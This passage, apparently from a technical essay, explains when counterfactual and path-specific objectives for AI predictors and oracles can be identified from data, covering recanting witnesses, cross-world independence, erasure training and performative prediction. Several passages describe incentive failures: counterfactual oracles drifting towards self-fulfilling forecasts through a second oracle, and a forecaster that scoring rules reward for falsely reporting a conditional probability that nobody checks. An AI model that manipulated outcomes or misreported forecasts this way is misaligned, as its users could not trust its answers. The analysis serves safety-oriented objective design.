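Avin and colleagues prove the negative result by constructing two models and comparing them, much as Models I and II were compared. In both, a variable R depends on a treatment and on a noise term with three equally likely values. R is 1 in two cases out of three without treatment and in one case out of three with it. Treatment raises R from 0 to 1 in a third of cases in one model and never does in the other. They then let R affect an outcome along two paths and cut one of them. Under the path-specific calculation, the probability that the outcome is 0 is zero in one model and one sixth in the other.

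A medical example from the paper shows that a small change in the graph can determine whether an experiment can answer a question. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so no active path leads from headaches to survival.

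The positive result depends on moving the cuts. If every arrow leaving a variable is cut, we can restore those arrows and cut the arrows entering it instead, without changing the effect. In the painkiller case, this moves the cut back from the painkillers to the headaches and then to the arrow from AZT to the headaches. When there is no recanting witness, all the cuts can be moved back until they lie on arrows that leave the cause itself. Each variable then needs only one value, either under the new treatment or under the default. If the noise terms are independent, the calculation splits into factors that can be estimated in separate experiments. In the painkiller case, these are the probability of each level of headache without AZT, and the probability of survival with AZT when an experimenter fixes the headaches at that level.

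Avin and colleagues note that the negative result doesn't hold for some special kinds of model, such as linear models. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and experiments can measure each coefficient. This exception doesn't apply here, because the bank's readers either buy or don't, and in Models I and II the effect of a forecast on them depends on their mood.

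The positive result may not hold when hidden causes link the variables. Suppose the output influences the readers' response along an active arrow and their opinion along a cut one, and unrecorded news influences both the response and the opinion. No single variable is a recanting witness, but the objective combines the response under one output with the opinion under another, and the news may make these dependent in a way that no experiment can reveal. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, extended the theory to such cases. His criterion is whether the graph contains a "recanting district", a group of variables linked by hidden causes that both an included path and an excluded path reach.

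### One decision or many

Farquhar and colleagues rely on this criterion when they call their objective "not identifiable from experiments", but they misstate it in two ways. They write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* variable with paths of the required kind, then name such a variable in their own graph. Taken literally, this would make their objective identifiable. The original theorem does not have this "no". They also allow the path from the cause to the witness to run anywhere in the full graph, whereas Avin and colleagues require it to be active. Neither error affects the conclusion, because the variable they name is a recanting witness under the original definition.

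That variable is S₁, the state of the ordinary, non-delicate part of the environment one step after the decision. The agent's action affects S₁ along an active arrow, and S₁ affects reward. S₁ also affects the delicate part at the next step, along an arrow that the designers have cut. In the simulated recommender system, S₁ is the users' loyalty. A good recommendation brings users back, and returning users both click on more articles and develop new tastes. The objective has to include the clicks that come from this loyalty and exclude its effect on tastes.

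With a single time step, S₁ cannot affect a later delicate state. The action influences the ordinary and delicate parts separately, and only the arrow from the action to the delicate part needs to be cut. There is therefore no recanting witness, which is why Farquhar and colleagues exempt single-step effects from their statement.

The bank example becomes a single-step problem if readers form their opinion of the company directly from the forecast, whether or not they buy the share. Suppose they buy on 60% of mornings after forecast 1, and think well of the company on 70% of mornings when there is no forecast. If the noise terms for buying and opinion are independent, the two match with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so forecast 1 scores 0.64. Every model with this graph, these frequencies and independent noise gives the same score. If the noise may be correlated, the score can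 be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0. The exemption for single steps therefore depends on independent noise terms, which Farquhar and colleagues include in their definition of a model.

### Assuming independence between worlds

The multiplication in the last example combined a response that would follow forecast 1 with an opinion that would form without a forecast. It relied on cross-world independence, which is the assumption that the response and the opinion are statistically independent even though they never occur together.

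Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, explain the assumption with a trial in which some smokers quit and others continue. Let X be 1 for people who continue to smoke and 0 for those who quit, let Z record high blood pressure a month later, and let Y record a heart attack within three months. The researchers want to know how often smokers would have heart attacks if smoking had no effect on their blood pressure. They assume that the following two things are independent of each other:

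- whether a person would have a heart attack as a smoker with blood pressure fixed at a given level;
- what that person's blood pressure would be if they quit.

The answer is then a weighted average of two frequencies from the trial:

P(heart attack) = P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1) × P(Z=1 | X=0) + P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=0) × P(Z=0 | X=0)

Suppose 10% of smokers with high blood pressure and 4% of other smokers have heart attacks, and 30% of quitters have high blood pressure. The result is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%.

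Models with independent noise terms, such as Pearl's, always satisfy cross-world independence. Robins developed an older kind of model that assumes independence only between values under the same combination of treatments. It gives the same answers about experiments, but it doesn't identify the 5.8%. In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen separate the questions answerable in Robins's framework from those that require Pearl's stronger assumption.

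Researchers could check the 5.8% directly if they could make people quit smoking, measure their blood pressure, return them to exactly their earlier state, and then have them smoke with their blood pressure held at the measured level. Robins and Greenland described this procedure in 1992. Robins and Richardson point out that it is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death. Trials can confirm each frequency in the formula, but not that the formula gives the quantity the researchers want.

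Even if readers' response and opinion are independent in every experiment, their response in one world may depend on their opinion in another. Suppose that, in the single-step version of the bank example, two fair coins are tossed each morning. Without a forecast, the first coin determines whether readers buy and the second determines their opinion. After forecast 1, the coins swap roles. Response and opinion are independent whether or not the bank publishes, and every experiment has the same distribution of results as it would with four separate coins. But the response after forecast 1 always equals the opinion readers would have formed without it, because the same coin determines both. The objective for forecast 1 is therefore 1.1, but someone who assumed independence across worlds would calculate 0.6.

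When there is a recanting witness, cross-world independence is not enough to settle the value, even if it holds. We need the joint distribution of the same variable under two treatments, such as W(0) and W(2), whereas cross-world independence concerns different variables in different worlds, such as one person's blood pressure in one and heart attack in another. One function and one noise term produce both W(0) and W(2), so we can't learn how the two values are jointly distributed from that term's independence of all the others. Even the graph that *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses to introduce path-specific effects has this structure, with a variable L that affects the outcome both through the mediator and without it.

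Robins and Richardson consider two further assumptions that would give an answer in that graph. One is that the values of L with and without treatment are independent. The other is that one value determines the other, for instance because treatment shifts everyone's value but preserves their ranking. The assumptions lead to different formulas. Neither restricts what researchers can observe, so researchers cannot use the data to choose between them, and Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to obtain an answer.

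For the bank's readers, the two assumptions lead to different decisions. If their responses under different outputs are independent, both forecasts score 0.6 and the system withholds. If their order is preserved, readers who would have bought without a forecast still buy after either one, both forecasts score 1.1, and the system publishes. Independence is hard to believe, because any lasting trait that affects readers in both cases would violate it, and some readers are presumably more inclined to buy than others whatever the bank publishes. But a preserved order is also a substantial assumption, and it is false in both Model I and Model II.

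Farquhar and colleagues write that their effects become identifiable with further assumptions "like counterfactual independence", which designers can make in simulated environments. Their definition of a model already includes independent noise terms, but their multi-step objective remains unidentifiable. They would also need an assumption about how a variable's values under two different actions are related. In a simulator, designers don't have to assume this relationship, because they control the random numbers. If the program reuses the numbers for both actions, it couples the two values in one particular way. If it draws new numbers for the second action, the values are independent. Either method gives the objective a definite value, but the programmer has to choose between them.

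### The dispute over the assumption

Critics object to cross-world independence because it leads to numerical predictions that no experiment could refute. Robins and Richardson trace this objection to a view of science associated with Karl Popper and cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a proponent. They also construct a case in which the formula gives the wrong answer even though the model correctly predicts the result of every experiment on its variables, so a researcher who trusted the formula would never discover the mistake.

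Pearl replied with a case in which the disputed quantity is useful and an experiment could measure it. Suppose a manufacturer is about to sell cigarettes without nicotine. Nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. People who smoke the new cigarettes will have the blood pressure of non-smokers while still inhaling the other toxins. Their rate of heart attacks is the quantity that the formula calculates, and public health officials would want to know it before the product goes on sale.

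Robins and Richardson accept that the example is convincing but argue that the story adds something the original model lacked, a division of smoking into two treatments, nicotine and everything else, which a manufacturer can separate. In a larger model with both treatments, the quantity is the effect of an ordinary intervention that removes the nicotine and keeps the rest. The same formula then follows without assuming cross-world independence. Once the new cigarettes exist, researchers can assign them at random and check whether the formula was right.

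Robins and Richardson don't claim that this vindicates the critics, because the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than the critics suggest. Many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical. Those that researchers do run depend on assumptions, for example that the participants resemble everyone else and that the intervention changes only its target. Robins and Richardson think looking for a real intervention behind a nested counterfactual is useful because it sometimes leads to a practical experiment and sometimes shows that the required intervention is far-fetched.

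Another defence of cross-world independence is that dependence between different variables always comes from common causes, so a researcher who includes all of them in the model can safely treat the remaining noise terms as independent. Robins and Richardson mention this position, although they say that Pearl gives different philosophical arguments for his view. The two-coin example shows how hard it is in practice to include every common cause. Each coin is a common cause of response and opinion, but it affects only one of them at a time, so the two are uncorrelated in every experiment. A researcher would see no sign in the data that the model lacked anything.

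*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) builds a general theory from the method of dividing a treatment into parts. The theory needs no cross-world quantities, and future trials can test its claims. Under Pearl's kind of model, it stays closely tied to nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness, as there is in the bank's objective. Dividing a forecast into parts might lead to a useful substitute objective, but the value of the original would remain unsettled.

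### The causal hierarchy theorem

Models I and II were built to disagree, but the causal hierarchy theorem implies that such pairs are not rare. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the theorem for models with finitely many possible values and no causal loops. It concerns the three kinds of question from the bank's first example: seeing, doing and imagining. The third level "collapses" to the second for a given SCM if every SCM that agrees with it about all experiments also agrees with it about all counterfactuals. Someone with the experimental results could then answer every counterfactual question. The theorem implies that this collapse almost never happens. Passive observation settles even less, because for every SCM there is another that matches all its observations but not all its experimental results.

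"Almost never" here means with probability zero. Bareinboim and colleagues treat SCMs that agree on all counterfactuals as one and represent each such group by a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in a many-dimensional cube. The points at which one level collapses to another have a total volume of zero, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. A point picked at random from any smooth distribution over the cube therefore has zero probability of being one of these exceptions.

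Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple exception in which X is a fair coin and Y copies X. Setting X to a given value always produces the same value of Y, so the data determine how the values of Y under different settings go together. Such exceptions have probability zero under a smooth distribution, but people can still meet them because engineers build deterministic mechanisms on purpose. For the same reason, a single quantity can be identifiable when most others are not. If the readers always bought after forecast 2, their response would match the stored opinion on exactly half of all mornings, and forecast 2 would score 0.6 in every model that fits the experiments.

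The theorem also doesn't specify which counterfactual questions experiments leave undecided, only that there is at least one. It compares all SCMs over the same variables, whatever their graphs. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result, because assumptions about the graph can make particular quantities identifiable, as with the score of 0.64 in the single-step example. Checking for a recanting witness is therefore more informative than the theorem about a particular path-specific objective.

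The theorem also does not guarantee a large disagreement. Its proof swaps two values of a variable with some small probability, which changes a counterfactual without changing the results of any experiment. In one of the paper's examples, about a drug and high blood pressure, the models differ by only 0.005 in the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure. In another, a patient has taken a treatment and died, and the probability that the patient would have survived without it is 0 in one model and 1 in the other, although both models fit the same experiments. Those two models are built like Models I and II. In one, the treatment changes nothing, and in the other it reverses what would have happened without it.

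## Which predictor objectives are affected

Every score in the bank's objective combines the readers' response to one output with the opinion they would have formed under another, so no experiment can determine the objective's value. But when an objective depends on only one world, even one that did not occur, designers can measure its average value by producing that world on a random sample of occasions.

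A randomised trial is enough to identify some counterfactual objectives, but the predictor sometimes has to learn from records that contain nothing like one. Other objectives, including the multi-step objective of Farquhar and colleagues, depend on a coupling that cannot be identified from trials or records.

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome without it

Suppose the bank's system reports a probability q that the share will rise, and the designers want to score q against the share's movement as it would have been if nobody had seen the forecast. Write Y(withhold) for that movement, with 1 for a rise and 0 for no rise, and S(q, y) for the score of report q when the outcome is y. The expected score is

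S(q, 1) × P(Y(withhold) = 1) + S(q, 0) × P(Y(withhold) = 0)

The probability that Y(withhold) equals 1 is the probability of a rise under do(withhold). Both are the share of noise settings for which the price rises when the bank stays silent. The system picks the report q, so q doesn't bring in a second world, and nothing in the formula depends on what happens when the bank publishes. The objective's expected value is therefore interventional, even though the objective sounds counterfactual.

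With the quadratic score, the penalty is (q − Y)². If the share rises with probability 0.3 when the bank withholds its forecast, the expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21

The best report is 0.3, with a penalty of 0.21. A report of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.46.

Now suppose publishing a forecast of 0.8 makes the share rise on 80% of mornings. Many couplings fit these two rates. The table shows the two extremes for 100 mornings.

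| Type of morning | Coupling A | Coupling B |
|---|---|---|
| Share rises with or without the forecast | 30 | 10 |
| Share rises only with the forecast | 50 | 70 |
| Share rises only without the forecast | 0 | 20 |
| Share rises in neither case | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, the share rises on 30 mornings without the forecast and on 80 with it. The best report in both is 0.3, with an expected penalty of 0.21.

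The designers still can't work out the score of a particular forecast they published, because the outcome without it never occurred, but they can know the average score. This is also why the twin-network diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* raises no identification problem, although its two copies of the world share their noise. The reward depends only on the unread copy, so each answer's expected reward would be the same if the other copy had separate noise.

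The derivation allows the system to use information, such as the morning's news, before it reports. The relevant probability is then the probability of a rise given this news under do(withhold). The argument fails if the forecast has influenced the information, because the score then combines facts from a world with the forecast and an outcome from a world without it.

An objective can be identifiable and still be the wrong one to use. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that when an answer assumes nobody will read it, anyone who does read it knows the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world, as it did for Armstrong and O'Rourke's company, which earned 7.8 instead of 6. The paper argues for forecasts that remain true after publication, even though several may qualify.

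How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. An investor who wants to know next year's profit needs the figure for the world where the forecast is public. A government asking about future dangers may prefer the figure for the world where it is not public, because the government wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar point about risks, where the best outcome is that people respond to the prediction by preventing what it describes.

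### Learning the same objective from published forecasts

Suppose the system has to learn from the bank's archive. On every morning in the archive the bank published a forecast of 0.8, and the share rose on 80% of those mornings. Here are two models that fit:

- Publishing has no effect. The share would have risen on 80% of mornings anyway, so the best report is 0.8.
- Publishing causes the rise. Without the forecast the share would have risen on 30% of mornings, so the best report is 0.3.

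Every morning in the archive has a forecast, so any rate from 0 to 1 for mornings without one would fit the archive equally well. The forecaster's good record doesn't narrow this range, because events forecast at 80% could happen 80% of the time even if the forecasts caused them.

Hospitals can face the same problem with more at stake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the estimate appears correct. With models that predict readmission, a high estimate can prompt follow-up care, after which the patient stays well and the estimate looks wrong, even if it correctly predicted what would have happened without the care. A new model trained on either set of records would learn what happens when staff act on the old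 model's estimates.

An experiment can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one between Models I and II. The bank can toss a suitably weighted coin each morning and withhold the forecast if it lands heads. On the mornings without a published forecast, the share should rise about 8 times in 10 if publishing has no effect, and about 3 times in 10 if publishing causes the rise. Suppose the bank waits for ten such mornings and concludes that publishing has no effect if the share rose on six or more, and otherwise that publishing causes the rise. If the mornings are independent, this rule gives the wrong verdict less than 5% of the time in either case.

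The experiment shows only what happens when an expected forecast is missing. Readers who are used to a daily forecast may take a missing one as bad news, so the outcome that morning may differ from what it would have been if the bank had never published forecasts. The designers have to decide which case they mean by "withhold".

### Erasure training

The training procedure for Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is this experiment, with a reward attached. Each question goes through the following steps:

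1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With some small probability an "erasure" occurs, and nobody gets to see the answer.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle gives an answer o about a quantity F, and E is the event that the answer is erased. The reward is S(F, o) if E occurs and 0 otherwise, so the oracle can raise its expected reward only by being accurate when E occurs. Since nobody reads o in that case, F does not depend on o. Under a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the expected value of F given E.

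Armstrong and O'Rourke write this as a conditional expectation, but because erasures happen at random, it equals the expectation under an intervention that hides the answer. The two would differ if the operators chose which answers to hide. For example, if they hid answers mainly on quiet trading days, the oracle would learn mainly what happens on those days.

Real erasures remove the incentive to influence people, because the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, and they also provide the missing observations of what happens without the answer. Erasures simulated inside a planning model, as in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, only remove the incentive. A planning model that has learned from the bank's archive may put the probability of a rise without the forecast at 0.8 or 0.3, and simulated erasures can't correct that estimate.

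If real erasures occur on 1% of questions, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. An automated system must also be able to settle the questions without anyone having read the oracle's answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment even when an erasure has hidden that answer.

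The procedure also depends on hidden answers staying hidden, and Rubi and Johannes describe several ways they could leak. Operators will probably still want an erased answer, so they may rephrase the question and ask again. If they read the second answer, the first is scored in a world that the oracle's views have influenced despite the erasure. A hidden answer can also leak through the answer to a different question if the two answers are logically connected. Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw part of this problem and warned against asking a second oracle after an erasure.

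A second oracle can make answers self-fulfilling even if nobody repeats a question. Suppose two laboratories each run a counterfactual oracle, and both ask about the company that would earn 6 without any forecast. When the first laboratory hides its oracle's answer, the public still reads the second oracle's, so the company earns 4.2 plus 60% of the second answer. If the second answer is 6, the first oracle's best answer is 7.8. The second oracle's best answer is then 8.88, and if the two keep adjusting to each other, they approach 10.5. An ordinary oracle would have published this same self-fulfilling figure, which hiding answers was supposed to prevent. This calculation ignores the rare occasions when both answers are hidden. The training data are accurate, but they measure profit when only one answer is hidden, and the designers wanted profit when both are hidden.

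Rubi and Johannes conclude that the counterfactual would have to be a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches a similar view about predictors in general. It suggests that ignoring the direct consequences of a model's own prediction is not enough, because other AI systems may anticipate that prediction and pass its influence on. The paper therefore proposes having the model predict a world with no powerful AI systems.

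The outcome in a world without other predictors is an ordinary interventional quantity, so it doesn't depend on a coupling. But nobody can run the experiment, because a laboratory can't remove every other predictor from the world on random days, the way it can withhold its own oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes say they don't know how to train for this counterfactual.

### Inferring the effect of forecasts from records

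Withholding forecasts at random may be costly, unpopular or unethical, so it would be useful to learn the effect of forecasts from existing records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when this is possible. They want to know the expected outcome for a person or company with given features if the forecast were set to any chosen value. They assume the records contain the information the forecaster used, the forecast and the outcome, and that no unrecorded cause influences both forecast and outcome.

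If the forecast is missing from the records, an analyst can only learn how features relate to outcomes under the old forecaster, and replacing the forecaster changes that relation. In a linear example with squared error, the extra error is the square of the forecast's effect on the outcome times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If each point of forecast moves the outcome by half a point and the new forecasts differ from the old by 0.4, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, repeats earlier advice to record predictions along with the other data.

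Recording the forecast isn't enough, however. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect is not identifiable if the old forecaster was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same forecast for the same features, unless one adds further assumptions. Suppose a share's price change is 2 × news + 0.5 × forecast, where "news" is a numerical measure of good news about the company, and the forecaster always published 4 × news. In the records, the price change is always 4 × news. Three rules fit these records perfectly:

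| Rule | Price change if news = 1 and a new forecaster publishes 0 |
|---|---|
| 4 × news (the forecast has no effect) | 4 |
| 1 × forecast (the forecast does everything) | 0 |
| 2 × news + 0.5 × forecast (the true rule) | 2 |

More records from the same forecaster would never separate the three rules, because news and forecast always move together.

Three conditions can break this link, the simplest being randomness in the old forecasts. If the forecaster added random noise to each figure, companies with the same news received different forecasts, and an analyst can compare those companies. The comparison covers only forecasts the noise made possible, so a little noise supports conclusions only about slightly different forecasts.

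The old forecaster may also have used a more complicated rule than the one that connects news to prices. If it published 4 × news + news², and the analyst knows that the direct effect of news on the price is linear, any curvature in the outcome must come from the forecast. The analyst can then calculate the coefficient of 0.5 from the size of the curvature. But if the direct effect of news could itself be curved, the records would again be consistent with a forecast that has no effect.

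Finally, the forecast may take only a few values. If the forecaster publishes "buy" whenever news exceeds a threshold, companies just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except for the forecast, so a jump in outcomes there measures the forecast's effect. Extending the result to companies far from the threshold requires assuming that the forecast's effect adds to the effect of the news.

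Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on US census data about income, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. With a deterministic linear forecaster, the trained model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, and under a new forecaster it did worse than a model that had ignored forecasts. When they added noise to the forecasts, made the forecasting rule quadratic or rounded the forecasts to four values, the trained model did as well as one trained under the new forecaster. Because the effects were simulated, the experiments confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real forecasts satisfy them.

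None of this automatically identifies what would happen without a forecast. Noise around published figures shows how readers react to a slightly higher or lower figure, but no figure is equivalent to publishing nothing. A bank that publishes only when the news is good enough is better placed to estimate that outcome, because its threshold separates cases with a forecast from cases without one.

The effect a trial measures also depends on who goes without the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume in their main results that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome, and they discuss what happens when it does. Suppose a person's outcome moves by 0.3 for each point of change in their own forecast and by 0.2 for each point of change in their neighbours' forecasts. A trial that changes the forecast for single individuals would measure an effect of 0.3 per point, but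 changing it for everyone has an effect of 0.5. For a public forecast, the bank would have to withhold it from all readers on random mornings, rather than from random readers every morning.

### Forecasts that don't depend on being published

Records of published forecasts can be enough when publishing a forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome "forecast-invariant" given some variable, such as the readers' response, if the outcome's distribution given that variable doesn't depend on the forecast.

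Suppose a forecast can affect the share price only by making people buy. In the records, the price rises on 90% of mornings when readers buy and on 10% of mornings when they don't. Publishing these two figures as a conditional forecast may change how often readers buy, but it doesn't make either figure false. A conditional forecast also resolves the epidemic example, in which no single probability of many infections could be correct. The forecaster can correctly publish that there will be few infections with social distancing and many without it.

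Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the graph makes the outcome forecast-invariant. This requires that every causal path from forecast to outcome pass through the variable in the condition, and that no hidden cause influence both that variable and the outcome. If some path bypasses the variable, there is a model with the same graph in which the outcome always differs from the forecast.

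Suppose a hidden cause, such as unrecorded news, affects both purchases and the price. Readers who buy after a gloomy forecast probably had some other reason to buy, such as good news, so their purchases are better evidence of a coming rise than purchases after a cheerful forecast. The 90% would then change with the forecast.

A forecaster can learn the correct conditional forecast from records of published forecasts if the outcome is forecast-invariant and every response has some chance of occurring whatever the forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that one round of retraining is enough if the forecaster's model can represent the truth, and that further rounds leave the forecast unchanged.

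The conditional figures also reduce what the bank must learn to score a forecast against the outcome without it. If the share rises on 90% of mornings when readers buy and 10% when they don't, an overall rate of 80% after the forecast means that readers buy on 87.5% of mornings with a forecast. The bank then only needs to learn how often readers buy without one. If they buy on 25% of mornings without a forecast, the share rises on 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of those mornings. The bank still has to observe some mornings without a forecast, but it can watch purchases without waiting for the price.

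Conditional forecasts create their own incentive problem, which Hudson also describes. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, somebody takes whichever of two actions the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the person takes the first action, and the expected squared penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for the first, the person takes the second, the penalty falls to about 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries the first action. The correct conditional forecast is identifiable here, but the usual scoring rules reward the forecaster for misreporting it.

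### Objectives that keep some influence and cut the rest

A small change to the bank's objective makes the coupling matter again. Suppose the share rises exactly when readers buy, so the table of couplings A and B also describes their purchases. The designers want forecasts that help readers but don't want to reward the system for moving the price, so they give it one point whenever the readers' decision after the forecast matches how the share would have moved without the forecast. The score then includes the forecast's effect on the decision but excludes the decision's effect on the price.

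The decision and the price match on mornings when the share rises in both worlds or in neither. Out of 100 mornings, this happens on 50 under coupling A and 10 under coupling B, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.5 or 0.1. Another forecast, which persuades readers to buy every morning, scores 0.3 under either coupling, because the share would have risen on 30% of mornings anyway. The system should therefore publish the 0.8 forecast under coupling A and the other forecast under coupling B, but no experiment can show which coupling holds. The readers' response is a recanting witness, because it affects the score along one path that the designers keep and another that they cut.

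Not every objective that compares two worlds has this problem. If the designers reward the average rise in a company's profit due to publication, they can measure profit with and without the forecast on different mornings and subtract the averages, because the average of a difference depends only on the two separate averages. The problem does arise if they penalise the system for each morning on which publication changes the share's movement. The number of such mornings depends on how outcomes with publication are paired with outcomes without it, and is 50 out of 100 in coupling A but 90 in coupling B.

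Objectives that span several steps can introduce a coupling through the system's own information. A system that forecasts every day could be scored against a world in which only today's forecast is missing. Withholding today's forecast at random is then sufficient, because everything the system knows dates from before the intervention. But designers worried about the accumulated influence of earlier forecasts might choose a world in which the bank has never published any. If the system saw the share rise after yesterday's forecast, it must then estimate whether the share would have risen without that forecast. This is the investor's question from the bank's first 100 mornings, and the trial and the records together only narrowed the answer to between 41% and 55%.

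The multi-step objective of Farquhar and colleagues has a similar difficulty even without such conditioning, because the state of the ordinary environment is a recanting witness. A longer trial doesn't help, since each run still follows only one sequence of actions. When data and assumptions do not determine a counterfactual distribution, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points to classical methods for bounding it.

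| Objective | Knowledge it needs | Can data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the outcome with this forecast withheld | Distribution of the outcome under do(withhold) | Yes, by withholding at random |
| The same, learned only from published forecasts | The same distribution | Not without further assumptions |
| Accuracy about a world without any predictors | Distribution of the outcome with every predictor absent | In principle, but nobody can run the experiment |
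| Accuracy about the outcome given the readers' response | Distribution of the outcome given each response | Yes, from published forecasts, if the outcome is forecast-invariant and every response occurs |
| Average gain from publishing | Average outcome with the forecast and without it | Yes, by withholding at random |
| Single-step objective that cuts only the output's direct influence on the delicate part | Joint distribution of different variables in different worlds | Only if one assumes independence across worlds |
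| Objective that keeps a variable's influence along one path and cuts it along another | Coupling of that variable's values under different outputs | Generally not, even with every experiment on single worlds |
| Accuracy about a world without earlier forecasts, given what has happened since | Coupling of outcomes with and without those forecasts | Generally only a range |

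## What fixes the counterfactual part of a learned model

A learned structural causal model always contains some coupling, so a predictor can compute its objective in the model even when no data can show which coupling is right. The bank's system would score forecast 2 at 0.1 if it had learned Model I, where forecast 2 reverses the readers' decision, and at 1.1 if it had learned Model II, where forecast 1 reverses it. Both models fit every experiment, so something other than the data determines which one the system learns. It could be the network's architecture, the way noise enters the network, or the random initial weights. For a predictor that weighs many causal models at once, it could also be the prior.

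### Why a larger network doesn't help

A large neural network trained on plenty of data may not recover the true causal model, even though a network with enough units can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows this for neural causal models, which are SCMs where every function is a feedforward network and every noise term is uniform between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for any SCM with finitely many possible values and no loops, some neural causal model matches it on all observations, experiments and counterfactuals. But it also proves that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so for almost every true SCM, some neural causal model fits the lower-level data perfectly and gives different answers at a higher level.

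These results are compatible because a network that can represent every SCM can represent both Model I and Model II. If the readers' mood is 1 whenever the noise term exceeds one half, a small network can represent either model. A more restricted network might be able to represent only one of them, and training would then always produce that one. Adding capacity removes this restriction without providing any information about the readers.

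The way noise enters the model can also change a counterfactual without changing the result of any experiment. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a casino with three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each day one machine pays out with probability 60%, one with 40% and one with 20%. A data scientist suspects that the casino guesses from a customer's mood which machine they will play, and always gives that machine the 40% probability. In her model, customers win 40% of the time on the machine they choose, and would also win 40% of the time on any machine an experimenter assigned them. But a customer who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0.

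In the true model, nothing links the customer's choice to the payouts, so the last figure should be 40%. The data scientist's model satisfies every constraint the true graph places on experiments, but it gets the counterfactual wrong because one noise term, the mood, affects both the choice and the payout. Building the model from the true graph, with separate noise terms, would have prevented this mistake. In the bank example, knowing the graph is not enough, because the disputed coupling lies inside a single function with a single noise term.

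### Fitting the data while pushing the answer up and down

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim use this freedom to test whether a quantity is identifiable. They train two copies of a neural causal model on the same data and the same graph. Both copies must fit the data, but one is trained to make the quantity as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two values agree, the quantity is identifiable and the procedure returns that value. Otherwise, it reports failure.

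For the bank's system, one copy would compute an expected score of 0.1 for forecast 2 and the other would compute 1.1, so the score is not identifiable. In the single-step version with independent noise, both copies would compute 0.64 for forecast 1.

Xia and colleagues prove that the test is always correct if the graph is correct, the data are unlimited and the optimization is perfect. In practice, their training loss adds two terms. One measures how far the model's samples are from the data, and the other rewards a higher answer in one copy and a lower answer in the other. The second term's weight starts large and shrinks during training, so that the fit to the data dominates at the end. They then use a statistical test to check whether the remaining gap between the copies' answers is real.

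They ran the procedure in 32 settings, which combined four causal quantities (including Pearl's natural direct effect), four graphs, and data with or without experiments. They also compared two ways of fitting the data. The first was a generative adversarial network, in which the model produces samples and a second network tries to distinguish them from real data. The second was maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the observed data as probable as possible.

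The adversarial version was more accurate on average. The likelihood version did slightly better when the quantity was identifiable but much worse when it was not. Xia and colleagues suspect that it tends to classify every quantity as identifiable. They consider this the dangerous kind of error, because someone may act on an estimate the data do not support.

A wide gap between two copies that both fit well is therefore strong evidence that a quantity is not identifiable, because the copies are the two conflicting models. A narrow gap is weaker evidence that the quantity is identifiable, because the optimizer may have failed to find the extreme models. The test problems were also small. All the variables were binary, and only one had more than one dimension (up to 16).

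### What ordinary training produces

People who train causal models usually fit the data once and use the resulting model's answer. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman, 2023) studies how wrong that answer can be even when the model fits well. One of its examples is a pair of SCMs with the same observational distribution but different counterfactuals. *Position* (2025), which argues for more rigorous synthetic tests in causal machine learning, adapts this pair and reports what a network learns from each.

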